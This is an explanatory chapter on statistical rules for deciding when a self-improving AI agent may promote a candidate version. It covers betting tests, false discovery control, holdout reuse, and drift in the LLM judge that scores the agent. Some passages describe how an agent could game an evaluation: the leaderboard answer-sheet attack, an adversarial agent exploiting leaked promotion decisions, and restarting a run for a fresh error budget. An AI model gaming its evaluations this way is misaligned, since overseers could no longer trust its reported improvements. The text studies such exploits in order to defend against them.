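As ZayxShawn makes clear, the proof covers one candidate at a time. An agent that tests 100 worthless candidates could still promote up to five of them on average. The proof also requires every new disagreement to be at best a fair bet given everything before it. That condition may fail if the proposing model wrote the candidate after seeing results on the same tasks.

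### How much to bet

A larger bet builds wealth faster when the candidate keeps winning, but each loss costs more. Suppose the candidate truly wins a share p of the disagreements. Because wealth multiplies from one bet to the next, its logarithm adds up, and the long-run growth rate is the average change in the logarithm:

g(λ) = p log(1 + λ) + (1 − p) log(1 − λ)

This is largest where its slope is zero, that is, where p/(1 + λ) = (1 − p)/(1 − λ). Solving gives λ = 2p − 1, so the bet is 0.2 for a candidate that wins 60% of disagreements and 0.5 for one that wins 75%. With this bet, a win multiplies the wealth by 2p and a loss multiplies it by 2(1 − p), so the wealth is exactly the likelihood ratio of a p-biased coin to a fair one. The communications engineer John Kelly popularized the rule in 1956.

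The candidate in the example won 24 of 40 disagreements, or 60%, so λ = 0.2 was the best constant bet in hindsight. No other constant bet would have finished above 2.2. But an agent cannot choose λ after seeing the results, because the proof requires it to place each bet before the outcome.

An agent that bets too much may never promote a candidate that is better than the incumbent. With λ = 0.5, wealth grows in the long run only if the candidate wins more than 63% of disagreements. If a candidate wins 60%, wealth tends to shrink by about 3% per disagreement. Unless early luck raises wealth enough for promotion, it falls close to zero, so the agent promotes this better candidate a little under half of the time, even with unlimited tasks.

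Ramdas and colleagues describe two ways to handle this. The agent can estimate p from the disagreements so far and adjust the next bet, with some smoothing so that it never stakes everything. Or it can split its initial wealth among several values of λ and add up the results. The mixture sequential test does the same with effect sizes.

### The price in power

The freedom to stop at any time makes real improvements harder to detect within a given number of tasks. For the earlier candidate, which is 4 points better and wins 60% of disagreements, the sign test with one look had 32% power at 40 disagreements. The betting test has about 23% with λ = 0.5 and less than 6% with λ = 0.2. λ = 0.2 is the best bet in the long run but a bad choice for a short experiment, where a larger bet is more likely to reach 20 in time.

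The gap narrows with more tasks. The single-look test needs about 770 tasks for 80% power. The betting test with λ = 0.2 needs a maximum of about 1,100, but it would stop after about 650 on average, because a better candidate's wealth often reaches 20 early. A worthless candidate's wealth rarely does, so the agent will usually run all 1,100 tasks on it. If most of the agent's ideas are worthless, the betting test may use more tasks in total. The agent can reduce that number by dropping candidates whose wealth has fallen very low, which sometimes loses a real improvement but never adds a false promotion.

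Holmes and Walker (2026), in *Predicting fixed-sample test decisions enables anytime-valid inference*, report a larger loss. When a single-look test had 90% power to detect an effect, an e-process given 2% more data detected it only 44% of the time. They say existing anytime-valid tests often need nearly twice the sample to match the single-look test's power.

Their alternative recovers most of the power by fixing a maximum sample size. After each observation, it calculates the probability that the ordinary test would reject the null hypothesis at the end if the remaining data contained no effect. The experiment stops once that probability reaches a threshold, which is chosen in advance by simulation to keep the overall error rate at 5%. In the same example, this test had 91% power, and it typically saves about a quarter of the sample when the effect is real. The test allows constant checking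 only up to the maximum sample size, so an agent that may later decide to collect more data can't rely on it.

All these comparisons assume that someone planned the single-look test for the right effect size. Johari and colleagues compared sequential and single-look tests on more than 40,000 past experiments from a commercial testing platform. When the single-look test was planned around the effect measured in that same experiment, which no one could have known beforehand, the sequential test sometimes needed two or three times as much data. When the planned effect was wrong by 30% or 50%, the sequential test was typically much shorter. An agent trying unfamiliar kinds of changes will often misjudge effects by at least that much.

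Stopping early also exaggerates the measured gain, whichever sequential test the agent uses. A candidate promoted after eight straight wins has a measured win rate of 100%, but its true win rate is almost certainly lower. The stopping rule controls false promotions, but the agent still needs shrinkage or a new measurement to estimate the size of the gain.

### Planned looks or continuous monitoring

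Companies disagree about which approach to use, mainly because their experiments differ. *Nobody Puts Bonferroni in a Corner* (Schultzberg, 2026) reports that Spotify uses group sequential tests almost exclusively, because they have more power when data arrives in batches.

*Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues at Meta, 2026) argues that because product teams have a deadline, an always-valid test reserves part of its error allowance for checks after the experiment has ended. The paper's design checks once a day from the fifth day. It launches the change if the final test is very likely to succeed, abandons it if success is very unlikely, and otherwise continues the experiment. Perini and colleagues applied the design to about 2,000 experiments that would normally run for 14 days, with a 10% error rate and a target of 80% power. The average run fell by 43% to 8.0 days, although some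 experiments could last up to 17 days. In simulation, O'Brien–Fleming and Pocock boundaries also shortened the runs by about a third.

Meta's design uses the ordinary significance threshold for the last day's test. It can do this because it abandons some worthless changes that would have passed by luck at the end, which offsets the false wins from the early looks. If a team ignores the signal to abandon a change and keeps collecting data, the change gets more chances to pass and the error guarantee no longer holds. Perini and colleagues found that people do hesitate to abandon changes, and they recommend that an automated agent carry out the decision, with exceptions only for data problems specified in advance. They left a direct comparison with always-valid tests for later, so their case against those tests depends on the argument about deadlines.

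Their design also corrects for returning users, a problem that any agent with live traffic would face. The users are mostly the same from day to day, so a second day of data adds less information than a day of new users would. An agent that treats the days as independent will underestimate the noise, and its error rate will be too high even if it uses the right boundaries.

Before Netflix releases new software to everyone, it runs a canary test, which gives the update to a small random group and compares their devices with a control group on the old version. A bad update harms viewers for as long as the test runs, and data arrives every second, so Lindon and colleagues monitor these tests continuously with confidence sequences. In one release, the test took about 65 seconds to detect that videos were starting more slowly. In another, it took 11 seconds to catch a bug that stopped some devices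 from playing at all. Netflix's earlier tests, which checked the data only once, would have taken 30 minutes or more. The continuous test also raised no false alarms in the simulation where the standard tests raised 57 and 64.

With that much data, the loss of power hardly matters. Lindon calls canary tests one of the clearest cases where anytime-valid methods beat group sequential ones. However, a canary test's null hypothesis is that the new version is no worse, so the test protects against blocking a good release rather than against a false promotion. A test that finds nothing has not shown that the release is safe. Lindon and colleagues therefore add a second stopping rule, which passes the update only when the confidence sequence shows that any deterioration is smaller than a tolerance the developer sets.

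An agent could use both approaches in the same experiment. Continuous monitoring suits the check for harm, where delay hurts users and large effects show up quickly. For the decision to promote, a few planned looks will usually find more of the small improvements, provided the agent can't extend the fixed number of tasks or days. Code outside the agent's control can enforce the plan, which answers the usual objection that people don't keep to it. If the agent decides how much data to collect, it needs a test that is valid whenever it stops.

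## Many decisions on the same data: false discovery and reused evaluation sets

An anytime-valid test limits the chance of falsely promoting one candidate, but an agent in a loop tests many. If it tests 100 worthless candidates at the 5% level, it will promote five of them on average. If the tests are independent, the chance that it promotes at least one is 99.4% (1 − 0.95¹⁰⁰).

The share of promotions that are false depends on how many of the agent's ideas are good. Suppose 10 of the 100 candidates are real improvements and the test detects half of them. The agent then promotes 5 real improvements and an average of 4.5 of the 90 worthless candidates, so 47% of its promotions are false even though each test has a false positive rate of only 5%. If half of its ideas were good, the same test would give 25 real promotions and 2.5 false ones, a false share of 9%. Greedy acceptance does much worse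 when good ideas are rare. With 10 real improvements in 100, about 82% of its promotions would be false at the acceptance rates calculated earlier (87% for a real gain of 4 points and 44% for no gain).

### Two ways to limit the total error

The familywise error rate is the probability of making at least one false promotion in the whole series. The simplest way to limit it, the Bonferroni correction, divides the allowed error by the number of tests. With 100 candidates and a 5% limit, each candidate must pass at the 0.05% level. The probability of any false promotion is then at most 100 × 0.05% = 5%, whether or not the tests are independent.

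This greatly reduces statistical power. The candidate from the first section, which is truly 4 points better and differs from the incumbent on 40 of 200 tasks, would need to win 31 of those 40 instead of 26. Its chance of promotion falls from 32% to less than 2%.

The false discovery rate is the expected share of promotions that are false, counted as zero when there are no promotions. Limiting this share lets an agent make a few mistakes as long as it also finds many real improvements. Benjamini and Hochberg introduced the idea in 1995, with a procedure for a batch of m tests:

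1. Sort the p-values from smallest to largest.
2. Compare the k-th smallest with k × q/m, where q is the false discovery rate one is willing to accept.
3. Find the largest k that passes, and accept the candidates with the k smallest p-values.

Suppose four of ten candidates have p-values of 0.001, 0.006, 0.013 and 0.019, and the other six have p-values above 0.05. With q = 5%, the first four limits are 0.005, 0.010, 0.015 and 0.020, so the procedure accepts all four. Bonferroni uses a limit of 0.005 for every candidate and accepts only the first. The fourth limit is 0.020 because ten worthless candidates would produce an average of 0.2 p-values below it, and 0.2 is 5% of four acceptances.

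When no candidate is a real improvement, every promotion is false, so the false share is 100% if the agent promotes anything and zero otherwise. The false discovery rate then equals the familywise error rate. Controlling the false discovery rate is therefore less strict than controlling the familywise error rate only when some candidates are real improvements.

### Spending an error budget as candidates arrive

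Benjamini and Hochberg's procedure needs all the p-values at once, but an agent has to decide on each candidate before it proposes the next. It could apply alpha spending to candidates instead of looks, giving the kth candidate a level of 0.05/[k(k + 1)]. These levels never add up to more than 5%, however long the run lasts, but they shrink fast, from 2.5% for the first candidate to 0.045% for the tenth and 0.0005% for the hundredth.

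In 2008, Foster and Stine proposed alpha-investing to slow this decline. *Online False Discovery Rate Control for LORD & SAFFRON* (2021) recounts how each test uses up part of an error budget and each discovery replenishes it, so that testing can continue indefinitely. A discovery allows further tests because the false discovery rate measures false discoveries as a share of all discoveries, so one more discovery leaves room for a little more error.

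LORD and SAFFRON, two widely used descendants, manage the budget differently. *Online error control for platform trials* (2022) expands LORD as "Levels based on Recent Discovery". A LORD test gets a larger allowance soon after a discovery, and the allowance shrinks as further tests fail. *SAFFRON* (2018) estimates how much of the budget has gone to worthless candidates. Only tests with p-values above some cutoff, such as 0.5, use up budget, because those p-values probably come from worthless candidates. This helps most when many candidates are good and their effects are strong.

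Either method may be of little help to an agent if few of its ideas work. The review *Online multiple hypothesis testing* (2022) reports that the methods' advantage in power over plain alpha spending grows with the number of tests and may vanish when tests are few and real effects are rare.

The standard guarantees for LORD and SAFFRON also require independent p-values, although the 2021 paper extends them to some kinds of positive dependence. An agent's results are rarely independent, since it scores its candidates on the same tasks. *Online multiple testing with e-values* (2023) removes this requirement with a method called e-LOND. It uses e-values, such as the final wealth in the betting test, which average at most 1 for a worthless candidate. After D promotions, candidate number t gets the level

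αₜ = α × γₜ × (D + 1)

where the weights γₜ are fixed in advance and add up to at most 1. The agent promotes the candidate if its e-value reaches 1/αₜ. With α = 5% and γₜ = 1/[t(t + 1)], the tenth candidate after two promotions gets a level of 0.14%, three times its level under alpha spending.

The proof is short:

1. Suppose the agent promotes a worthless candidate after D earlier promotions. The run will end with at least D + 1 promotions, so this mistake adds at most 1/(D + 1) to the false share.
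2. The candidate's e-value, e, was at least 1/αₜ, so αₜ × e is at least 1. The mistake therefore adds at most αₜ × e/(D + 1), which equals α × γₜ × e.
3. Since e averages at most 1 for a worthless candidate, the average contribution is at most α × γₜ. Over the whole run, these contributions add up to at most α.

Nothing in these steps requires one e-value to be independent of another.

### How TRUST sets its thresholds

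Gao, Qi and Cui (2026), in *Trustworthy Recursive Self-Improvement with Statistical Guarantees*, adapt this approach to self-improving agents. Their acceptance rule, TRUST, starts with a budget q for a run of T rounds. In round t, with B of the budget left and R promotions so far, it works as follows:

1. Choose the fraction ρ of the remaining budget to spend. The default is 1/(T − t + 1), an equal share for every round still to come.
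2. Set the test level to ρ × B × (R + 1), up to a fixed maximum.
3. Promote the candidate if its wealth in a betting test reaches 1 divided by that level.
4. Subtract the level divided by R + 1 from the budget, whatever the decision.

Gao and colleagues use q = 30% and T = 30, so with default shares every round uses 1 percentage point of the error budget. The test level is 1% at first, so the wealth must reach 100. A promotion doesn't restore any of the budget, but it raises the test level in later rounds without using more budget per round. After three promotions, the level is 4% and a wealth of 25 is enough. In the betting test from the previous section with λ = 0.5, this reduces the number of straight wins needed from 12 to 8.

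A language model can change the default share after reading about the candidate and earlier rounds. If it doubles the share in the first round, the level rises to 2%, which leaves slightly less for each later round. The guarantee holds even if the model judges badly, because it must choose the share before the new results arrive.

TRUST's guarantee is weaker than a limit on false promotions as defined here, because it counts a promotion as an error only if the candidate is worse than the incumbent by at least a chosen tolerance. Gao and colleagues allow this tolerance because it makes real improvements easier to accept, and they set it at 10 points. With their settings, the theorem guarantees that, on average, at most 30% of promotions lose 10 points or more. The rule did much better than this in their experiments.

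### What goes wrong when an agent reuses the tasks

All of these corrections assume that each test is valid. That assumption can fail when an agent uses its scores to design the next candidate and then tests that candidate on the same tasks.

*The Ladder* (Blum and Hardt, 2015) describes a simple attack on machine-learning leaderboards. Suppose an evaluation has 200 yes-or-no questions, and an agent knows nothing about the answers.

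1. It submits 200 sheets of random answers and sees the score of each.
2. It keeps the sheets that scored at least 50%, which is about half of them.
3. It writes a new sheet, answering each question the way most of the sheets it kept did.

Each sheet the agent kept is right slightly more often than not, and the majority vote combines these small advantages. The new sheet will score about 71% on these questions and 50% on any others. A sheet written without seeing any scores would do this well only a few times in a billion, so the new sheet would easily pass a Bonferroni correction for all 201 submissions. The correction adjusts for the number of sheets the agent tried, but not for its use of information about the answers to build the last one.

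An agent can do a milder version of this without intending to, for example by merging all the edits that raised its score. *Generalization in Adaptive Data Analysis and Holdout Reuse* (Dwork, Feldman and colleagues, 2015) simulates an ordinary analyst who makes this mistake. The analyst had 10,000 training examples and 10,000 holdout examples, each with 10,000 attributes and a random label. She picked 500 attributes that correlated with the label in both sets and combined them into a classifier. Its accuracy was over 63% on both sets, although no classifier could truly do better than 50%. The holdout set did not reveal the error because she had already used it to choose the attributes. Cross-validation would not have helped either, since it would use the same data to choose the attributes and test the classifier.

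### Limiting what the agent learns from each test

One remedy is Thresholdout, an algorithm by Dwork and colleagues that answers the agent's queries while revealing very little about the holdout set. The agent can study its training set freely but can reach the holdout set only through the algorithm, which compares a candidate's average score on the two sets. If the scores are close, the algorithm returns the training score, so the agent learns only that the two agree. If they are far apart, it returns the holdout score with random noise added and deducts one unit from an overfitting budget. When the budget runs out, it stops answering. The comparison also includes noise, so that no single holdout example has much influence on what the agent learns.

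In the simulation with random labels, this kept the classifier's reported accuracy close to 50%. When 20 of the attributes were related to the label, the analyst still found a good classifier. The number of questions the algorithm can answer grows exponentially with the size of the holdout set, but *The Generic Holdout* (2018) points out that the number of bad hypotheses it can handle grows only quadratically.

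The formal guarantee is of little use for small evaluation sets. The theorem requires more than a million holdout examples to answer 100 questions to within 10 points with 95% confidence, even with the smallest overfitting budget. Dwork and colleagues say the theoretical settings are not meant for direct use, and their simulation used less noise than the proof requires.

Blum and Hardt protect a leaderboard with a simpler mechanism, the Ladder. It publishes a new score only if a submission beats the previous best by more than a fixed step. Otherwise it repeats the previous best, so a participant cannot tell whether a submission narrowly missed the threshold or did much worse. With the Ladder, the random sheets in the attack reveal little because most of them do not produce a new score.

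The proof counts the reply histories a participant could have seen. If scores run from 0 to 1 and the step is 0.1, the published score can improve only about ten times, so a short list of rounds and scores describes the full history. The number of such lists is limited, and an ordinary error bound that covers all of them also covers the one that occurs. With k submissions and n examples, the Ladder's worst error grows roughly as (log k/n)^(1/3), whereas the error of a leaderboard that publishes every score grows as √(k/n) under the attack. For 100 submissions on 200 tasks, however, the Ladder's bound is above 50 points whatever the step, so it offers no useful protection.

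A version of the Ladder without a fixed step publishes a score when the lead exceeds one standard error. When Blum and Hardt tested it with 4,000 hidden labels, the attack produced only a small bias, while the score on an ordinary leaderboard became badly inflated. The Ladder keeps the best published score close to the truth. But a lead of one standard error corresponds to a significance level of about 0.15, so an agent that used this threshold to accept candidates would still promote some worthless ones.

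*Toward a Better Understanding of Leaderboard* (2015) finds the Ladder fairly robust to many submissions but possibly vulnerable to a participant with many accounts. A team of agents could create the same weakness if each agent had its own Ladder on the same tasks and they shared results.

TRUST adds an allowance for reuse without changing the feedback. Each round draws tasks at random from a fixed pool, and the rule keeps track of which ones have been used. As the chance of drawing a used task rises, the candidate needs a better result. With Gao and colleagues' settings, the rule requires evidence that the candidate is less than 10 points worse than the incumbent when every task in the pool is new, and less than 8 points worse once every task has been used.

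This works only if reuse inflates an unacceptable candidate's score by no more than those 2 points. Gao and colleagues state this as an assumption and give no method for estimating the right allowance from data. The answer-sheet attack adds 21 points and Dwork and colleagues' analyst gained 13, so the assumption can fail badly. Those are extreme cases, and Blum and Hardt saw little overfitting in a real competition, but the guarantee still depends on an allowance the user has to guess.

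### REUSE: returning only the decision

*Which Self-Improvements Should We Trust?* (Sun, Zeng and colleagues, 2026) avoids guessing by restricting the feedback further. Under its acceptance rule, REUSE, the agent learns only which candidate the rule promoted, if any, and never sees a score from the evaluation set.

Suppose the agent proposes K candidates per round and has made p promotions before round t. Those promotions could have happened in any p of the previous t − 1 rounds, and each could have gone to any of K candidates. The number of possible histories is therefore

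C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ

where C(t − 1, p) is the number of ways to choose p rounds out of t − 1. If the agent sees only decisions, each possible history determines which candidates it would propose next, without any further information from the evaluation set. An ordinary test of those candidates is then valid. REUSE sets aside some error for every history that could have occurred, so it is covered whichever one does.

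The budget for a single comparison is

δ = α/[t(t + 1) × (p + 1)(p + 2) × C(t − 1, p) × Kᵖ⁺¹]

The first two factors in the denominator spread the total error α over rounds and numbers of promotions. The rest divides it among the possible histories and the K candidates in the current round.

For example, suppose the agent is in round 10 after two promotions, with eight candidates per round and α = 5%. There are 36 ways to place two promotions in nine rounds and 64 ways to choose the winners, which makes 2,304 possible histories. Each history has eight candidates, so the rule has to cover 18,432 comparisons. The budget for this round and number of promotions is 0.05/(110 × 12), or about 0.000038. Dividing it evenly leaves about 2 in a billion for each comparison.

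REUSE spends half of that on a sign test and half on a lower limit for the size of the gain. Sun and colleagues derive an approximate formula for the smallest gain that the test can reliably detect:

smallest gain = √[2d × ln(2/δ)/n]

Here n is the number of tasks and d is the share on which the two versions disagree. Because δ appears inside a logarithm, making it a million times smaller does not make the required gain a million times larger. With d = 20%, the formula gives these results:

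| Round | Promotions so far | Budget per comparison | Smallest gain, 200 tasks | Smallest gain, 10,000 tasks |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0.0016 | 12.0 points | 1.7 points |
| 10 | 0 | 0.00003 | 14.9 points | 2.1 points |
| 10 | 2 | 0.000000002 | 20.3 points | 2.9 points |
| 200 | 5 | 5 × 10⁻²³ | impossible | 4.6 points |

Two versions that disagree on 20% of tasks can't differ by more than 20 points, so the third row is already at that limit for 200 tasks. Under the exact test, a candidate there would need to win at least 38 of the 40 disagreements to be promoted. By round 200, even winning all 40 would not be enough. An agent with 200 tasks can therefore use REUSE for only a few rounds, while one with 10,000 can still find moderate improvements late in a long run.

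The agent can lower the requirement by using development data to pick one candidate before the test. With K = 1, the smallest gain in round 10 after two promotions falls to 17.0 points on 200 tasks and 2.4 points on 10,000.

Reusing tasks this way can still be better than dividing them up. Suppose an agent has 2,000 tasks for ten rounds. It could use 200 new tasks in each round, which would leave it free to study every score afterwards. With alpha spending over rounds and eight candidates in each, the smallest detectable gain in round 10 would be about 14 points. If it instead reused all 2,000 tasks in every round under REUSE, the smallest detectable gain after two promotions would be 6.4 points. But the agent would get no hint about why a candidate failed, which could make its next proposals worse.

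Decisions alone leak information about the evaluation set, which is a reason to count histories even when the agent sees nothing else. Dwork and colleagues used a similar count for yes-or-no answers in 2015. Sun and colleagues construct an agent that exploits the leak. It attaches a different random feature to each of many slightly improved candidates. When a candidate is promoted, the agent learns that the evaluation set happens to favour that candidate's feature. After enough promotions, it combines the favoured features in one candidate with no true gain, and this candidate passes. Sun and colleagues prove that, for a broad class of threshold rules, the required evidence must grow about as fast as it does under REUSE to stop such an agent. The construction uses artificial scores and an agent designed to cause trouble, so a less demanding rule might be safe with ordinary agents.

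### What breaks the guarantee

REUSE depends on two assumptions. The first is that the evaluation set is a random sample of the relevant tasks, independent of the starting system, the development data and anything else that shaped the search. This assumption fails if the language model's training data included the benchmark, if some evaluation tasks also appear in the development data, or if someone tuned the starting system on evaluation tasks.

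The second assumption is that the evaluation set influences the agent only through the promotion decisions. A score in a log file would violate it, as would a list of failed tasks or a hint from an engineer who has seen the results. Many current loops, including YouTube's and Yang and Xu's, violate it by design because they use past scores to guide new proposals. To use REUSE, their developers would have to keep a separate evaluation set that the agents never see.

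*Statistical Gödel Machines* (Wu, Yin and colleagues, 2025) instead requires valid new evidence for every attempt. The agent may study earlier results, because it must commit to the candidate before anyone collects the new data. The paper also proves that randomly redrawing tasks from a fixed pool gives a valid test, but only of performance on that pool. If the agent has learned the pool's quirks, the test may correctly confirm an improvement that doesn't exist outside the pool.

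Their protocol also requires code outside the agent's control to hold the evaluation data and reserve part of the error budget for each attempt before revealing any results. Failed and interrupted attempts count against the budget too. The agent must not be able to restart the run with a fresh budget, because that would give it unlimited chances.

### Which guarantee does an agent need?

The proposed rules promise different things, and each depends on an assumption about the data.

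| Rule | What it limits | What it assumes about the data |
|---|---|---|
| PACE | The chance of promoting any one worthless candidate | Each new disagreement is at best a fair bet, even on reused tasks |
| TRUST | The expected share of promotions that lose more than a tolerance | Reuse flatters bad candidates by no more than a chosen allowance |
| Statistical Gödel Machine | The chance of any false promotion in the whole run | Every attempt gets new evidence |
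| REUSE | The chance of any false promotion in the whole run | The agent sees only decisions |

ZayxShawn, who developed PACE, argues that a guarantee for each decision is enough. Adding an online false discovery correction made PACE so cautious that it sometimes missed the one real improvement available. ZayxShawn also argues that because PACE tests every candidate at 5%, its error rate per decision does not build up as it does under greedy acceptance. But the total number of errors still grows as PACE tests more candidates. If 10% of an agent's ideas are good and it detects half of them, testing at 5% would make 47% of its promotions errors. ZayxShawn leaves the effect of reusing tasks as a question for experiment.

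Gao and colleagues object to whole-run (familywise) guarantees because enforcing them means rejecting too many useful changes. In their experiments, two familywise rules accepted almost nothing. They prefer to limit the share of promotions that are bad, which lets a successful agent promote more changes.

Under TRUST, ten easy improvements raise the default test level from 1% to 11%, unless the fixed maximum is lower. The danger is that a large, risky change tested afterwards needs much less evidence to pass than it would have at the start. The false share also counts every promotion equally, so many trivial successes can offset one serious mistake.

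The tolerance also lets losses accumulate. Three promotions that each lose 9 points would lose 27 points in total, and none would count as an error under TRUST. Wu and colleagues cite earlier work on updates to medical prediction models, in which Feng and others call this gradual decline "bio-creep".

Wu and colleagues want to limit the chance of even one false promotion because each promotion affects what the agent tries next. Restoring an old version does not recover the computing time used after a false promotion, or the improvements the agent might have found otherwise. If their rule's assumptions hold, there is a 95% probability that every promotion is a real improvement, so performance never falls. This does not guarantee any progress, since an agent that rejects every change also meets the standard.

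Whether this stricter guarantee is practical depends mainly on how many tasks are available. For an even chance of detecting a 4-point gain when the two versions disagree on 20% of tasks, a single test at the 5% level needs about 340 tasks, while the hundredth candidate under alpha spending needs about 2,400. Testing on that many tasks may be feasible if a program can generate and grade new ones, but hardly if each task requires a human judgment or a week of user data.

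A whole-run guarantee seems worth using despite that drawback when a single bad promotion could do lasting harm, or when someone has to vouch for every change. For many small changes that are easy to reverse, it makes more sense to limit the share of promotions that are false, provided that "false" includes small losses and risky changes have a separate budget. A guarantee for each decision is enough for a short run, but a longer run also needs a later check on new tasks, because false promotions can keep accumulating as long as the agent runs.

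## When conditions change: real shifts, passing shifts and overcorrection

The corrections so far help an agent tell a real gain from luck, but a real gain can still be temporary. Users get used to a change, a season ends, or the scoring system changes. Statisticians call such change over time non-stationarity. An agent can err by treating a passing shift as permanent, or by keeping an old conclusion after conditions have really changed.

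### Gains that fade and gains that grow

When a website introduces a new feature, some users click on it out of curiosity and then lose interest, which is called a novelty effect. The opposite is a primacy effect, in which experienced users are slower with a new layout until they learn it, so the change looks worse at first than it is. An experiment with badges at Pinterest raised the number of daily users by 7% at first but by only 2.5% later, according to *Evaluating for the Long Term* (Sigerson, Cunningham and colleagues, 2026). The paper collects what 26 experts from 15 online platforms and four universities know about such changes.

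The experts agreed that effects often change in size but rarely in direction. In 200 tests at Netflix, the launch decision after two weeks matched the decision after two months 95% of the time. Some of these matches may come from ideas that failed at both points.

The exceptions often involve the quality of content, so they matter for agents that tune recommendations. Facebook turned off some of its filters against clickbait and similar material for a random group of users. After a month these users were more active than others, but after two years they were less active. When YouTube ranked "trashy" videos lower, watch time was down 0.5% after three weeks but higher than in the control group after three months. An agent that judged both changes on a few weeks of data would have kept the first and discarded the second.

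Many apparent trends are only noise. *Trustworthy Online Controlled Experiments* (Kohavi, Deng and colleagues, 2012) shows a graph from Microsoft comparing two identical versions. The estimated effect starts well below zero and climbs steadily for four days, as if users were learning to like a new feature. The first day's result was low by chance, and the running average moved back towards zero as more data arrived. When there is no real effect, the first day's estimate has a 67% chance of falling outside the 95% range for a three-week estimate.

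Weekly cycles can also be mistaken for novelty effects. *Automatic Detection and Diagnosis of Biased Online Experiments* (2018) looks for novelty effects in the trend of single-day results, but an experiment that starts on a weekend can produce the same pattern. Kohavi and colleagues therefore treat one week as the minimum run. Even a full week can be unusual. *Controlled Experimentation in Continuous Experimentation* (2021) notes that results from the Christmas shopping week may not hold in January.

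### When the judge changes

Many agents get their scores from an LLM judge, a language model that grades outputs against written instructions. In *LLM Judges as Raters*, Sunkavalli (2026) had older and newer models from the same provider grade the same essays. Each of the five model changes shifted the average score, one by 133 points on a 1,000-point scale.

If a new judge scores differently, an agent that compares a candidate's new score with the incumbent's stored score would mistake that shift for an effect of its own change. Storing the score reduced false promotions in the earlier example only because the scoring stayed the same. A more lenient judge gives every later candidate an unearned advantage over the incumbent, while with a stricter one the loop may reject everything.

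Rescoring both versions with the same judge cancels a shift that affects them equally, but it does not help when the new judge ranks work differently or stops distinguishing good from bad. Zhang and Yang (2026), in *LLM-as-a-Judge Version Shift*, found both problems in one update of a Mistral model. The new version gave 93% of research proposals the same score, and 59% of the top 30% changed. It still wrote specific criticisms of each proposal, so a person reading them might not have noticed the problems. Zhang and Yang recommend testing a new judge on a small set of known cases, using about 200 calls, before it scores anything important.

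A falling score can also mean that the product has become worse. *Who Drifted* (Li, 2026) separates the two causes by having the current judge regularly rescore a fixed set of items that people have already labelled. Changes to the product can't affect these items, so if their scores move, the judge has changed. A betting test tracks the gap between the judge's scores and the human labels. In Li's experiments, it detected a real version change in all 60 runs. The usual practice of repeating an ordinary significance test on the most recent data runs into the peeking problem again, and it raised false alarms on 75% of streams in which nothing had changed.

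*PromptOps* (2026) points out that an unchanged judge can lose agreement with human standards because the cases it sees have changed. A fixed set of old labelled items would not reveal this, so people also need to label some recent cases.

### How a changing traffic split reverses a comparison

Suppose an agent tests a new checkout page on 10,000 visitors a week. In the first week, it shows the new page to 10% of them. Nothing breaks, so it raises the share to 50% in the second week. That week happens to include a sale, when far more visitors buy.

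| | Incumbent | Candidate |
|---|---|---|
| Week 1 | 450 of 9,000 buy (5.0%) | 45 of 1,000 buy (4.5%) |
| Week 2 (sale) | 500 of 5,000 buy (10.0%) | 475 of 5,000 buy (9.5%) |
| Both weeks | 950 of 14,000 buy (6.8%) | 520 of 6,000 buy (8.7%) |

The candidate does worse in each week but looks almost 2 points better overall because most of its visitors came during the sale. This reversal is an example of Simpson's paradox. *Seven Pitfalls to Avoid when Running Controlled Experiments on the Web* (2009) warns that a company can easily pick the wrong winner because of it when gradually raising a new version's traffic.

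A concurrent control group, which uses the incumbent over the same period, prevents the error. Within each week the sale affects both rates equally, so its effect drops out of the difference, and the candidate is half a point behind. A fixed split also works, because both versions then receive the same mix of ordinary and sale traffic. If the split has to change, the agent should calculate the difference for each week and average those differences, weighted by each week's total traffic.

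A multi-armed bandit is an algorithm that keeps shifting traffic toward whichever version seems best. *Best of Three Worlds* (Fiez, Nassif and colleagues, 2024) describes a marketing test at Amazon that used Thompson sampling, a bandit method that gives each version traffic according to the probability that it is the best. After eight days most of the traffic went to message A, although message B had the higher daily rate on most days. B was left with too little traffic for the final test to settle which message was better.

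Fiez and colleagues instead estimate what each version would have earned if it had received all the traffic. They give more weight to results from visitors who saw a version they were unlikely to see, so a visitor who had a 10% chance of seeing it counts ten times. This removes the bias but makes the estimate noisy when a version's share of traffic is very small. Their algorithm therefore splits traffic equally among the remaining versions and drops a version only once it is clearly behind.

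A bandit can also fail at its main purpose, which is to earn more during the test. The Unofficial Google Data Science Blog's *Changing assignment weights with time-based confounders* (2020) simulates a fantasy football site where frequent users prefer the new version and infrequent users prefer the current one. Frequent users tend to arrive first, so Thompson sampling often commits to the new version too early. Thompson sampling produced fewer premium sign-ups than a test with a fixed split in 267 of 300 simulations. YouTube's online agent reassigns live traffic every day, so it would face the same risk if it pooled results across days.

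### Deming's funnel: the cost of correcting noise

An agent can also do harm by reacting to every reading. The statistician W. Edwards Deming demonstrated this by dropping marbles through a funnel aimed at a target. Each marble rolls a little way in a random direction, and the operator may move the funnel after each drop. Quality America's *tampering effects and diagnosis* lists the four rules that Deming compared. Along a single line, with σ² as the variance of the random roll, they have these results:

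| What the operator does after each drop | Variance of the k-th landing point |
|---|---|
| 1. Leaves the funnel over the target | σ² |
| 2. Moves the funnel from its present position to cancel the last error | 2σ² from the second drop on |
| 3. Sets the funnel as far from the target as the last marble, on the opposite side | kσ² |
| 4. Sets the funnel over the spot where the last marble landed | kσ² |

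Rule 2 doubles the variance, although it looks the most sensible. If the funnel is at position f, measured from the target, and the first marble rolls by ε₁, it lands at f + ε₁. The operator moves the funnel back by that distance, to f − (f + ε₁) = −ε₁, so the second marble lands at ε₂ − ε₁. The two rolls are independent, so their variances add up to 2σ², and the typical miss is 41% larger than if the operator had done nothing. Rules 3 and 4 are worse because each error carries over into the next position. Reshef writes in *Tampering with a System vs. System Improvement* that under rule 3 the system "explodes".

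An agent follows rule 2 if it adjusts a spending limit or a ranking weight every morning to cancel the previous day's error. If it cancels only a fraction λ of each error, the variance of a stable process settles at 2σ²/(2 − λ). Correcting 10% of each error therefore raises the variance by only about 5%, while correcting all of it doubles the variance.

### Telling a real shift from ordinary variation

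Deming called needless adjustment "tampering". To avoid it, an agent must distinguish ordinary variation, which a stable process produces all the time, from a shift with a specific cause. Walter Shewhart developed the control chart for this in the 1920s. A simple version has three steps:

1. Take readings over a period when the process was stable, and calculate their mean and standard deviation.
2. Draw limits three standard deviations above and below the mean.
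3. Leave the process alone while new readings stay inside the limits, and look for a cause when one falls outside.

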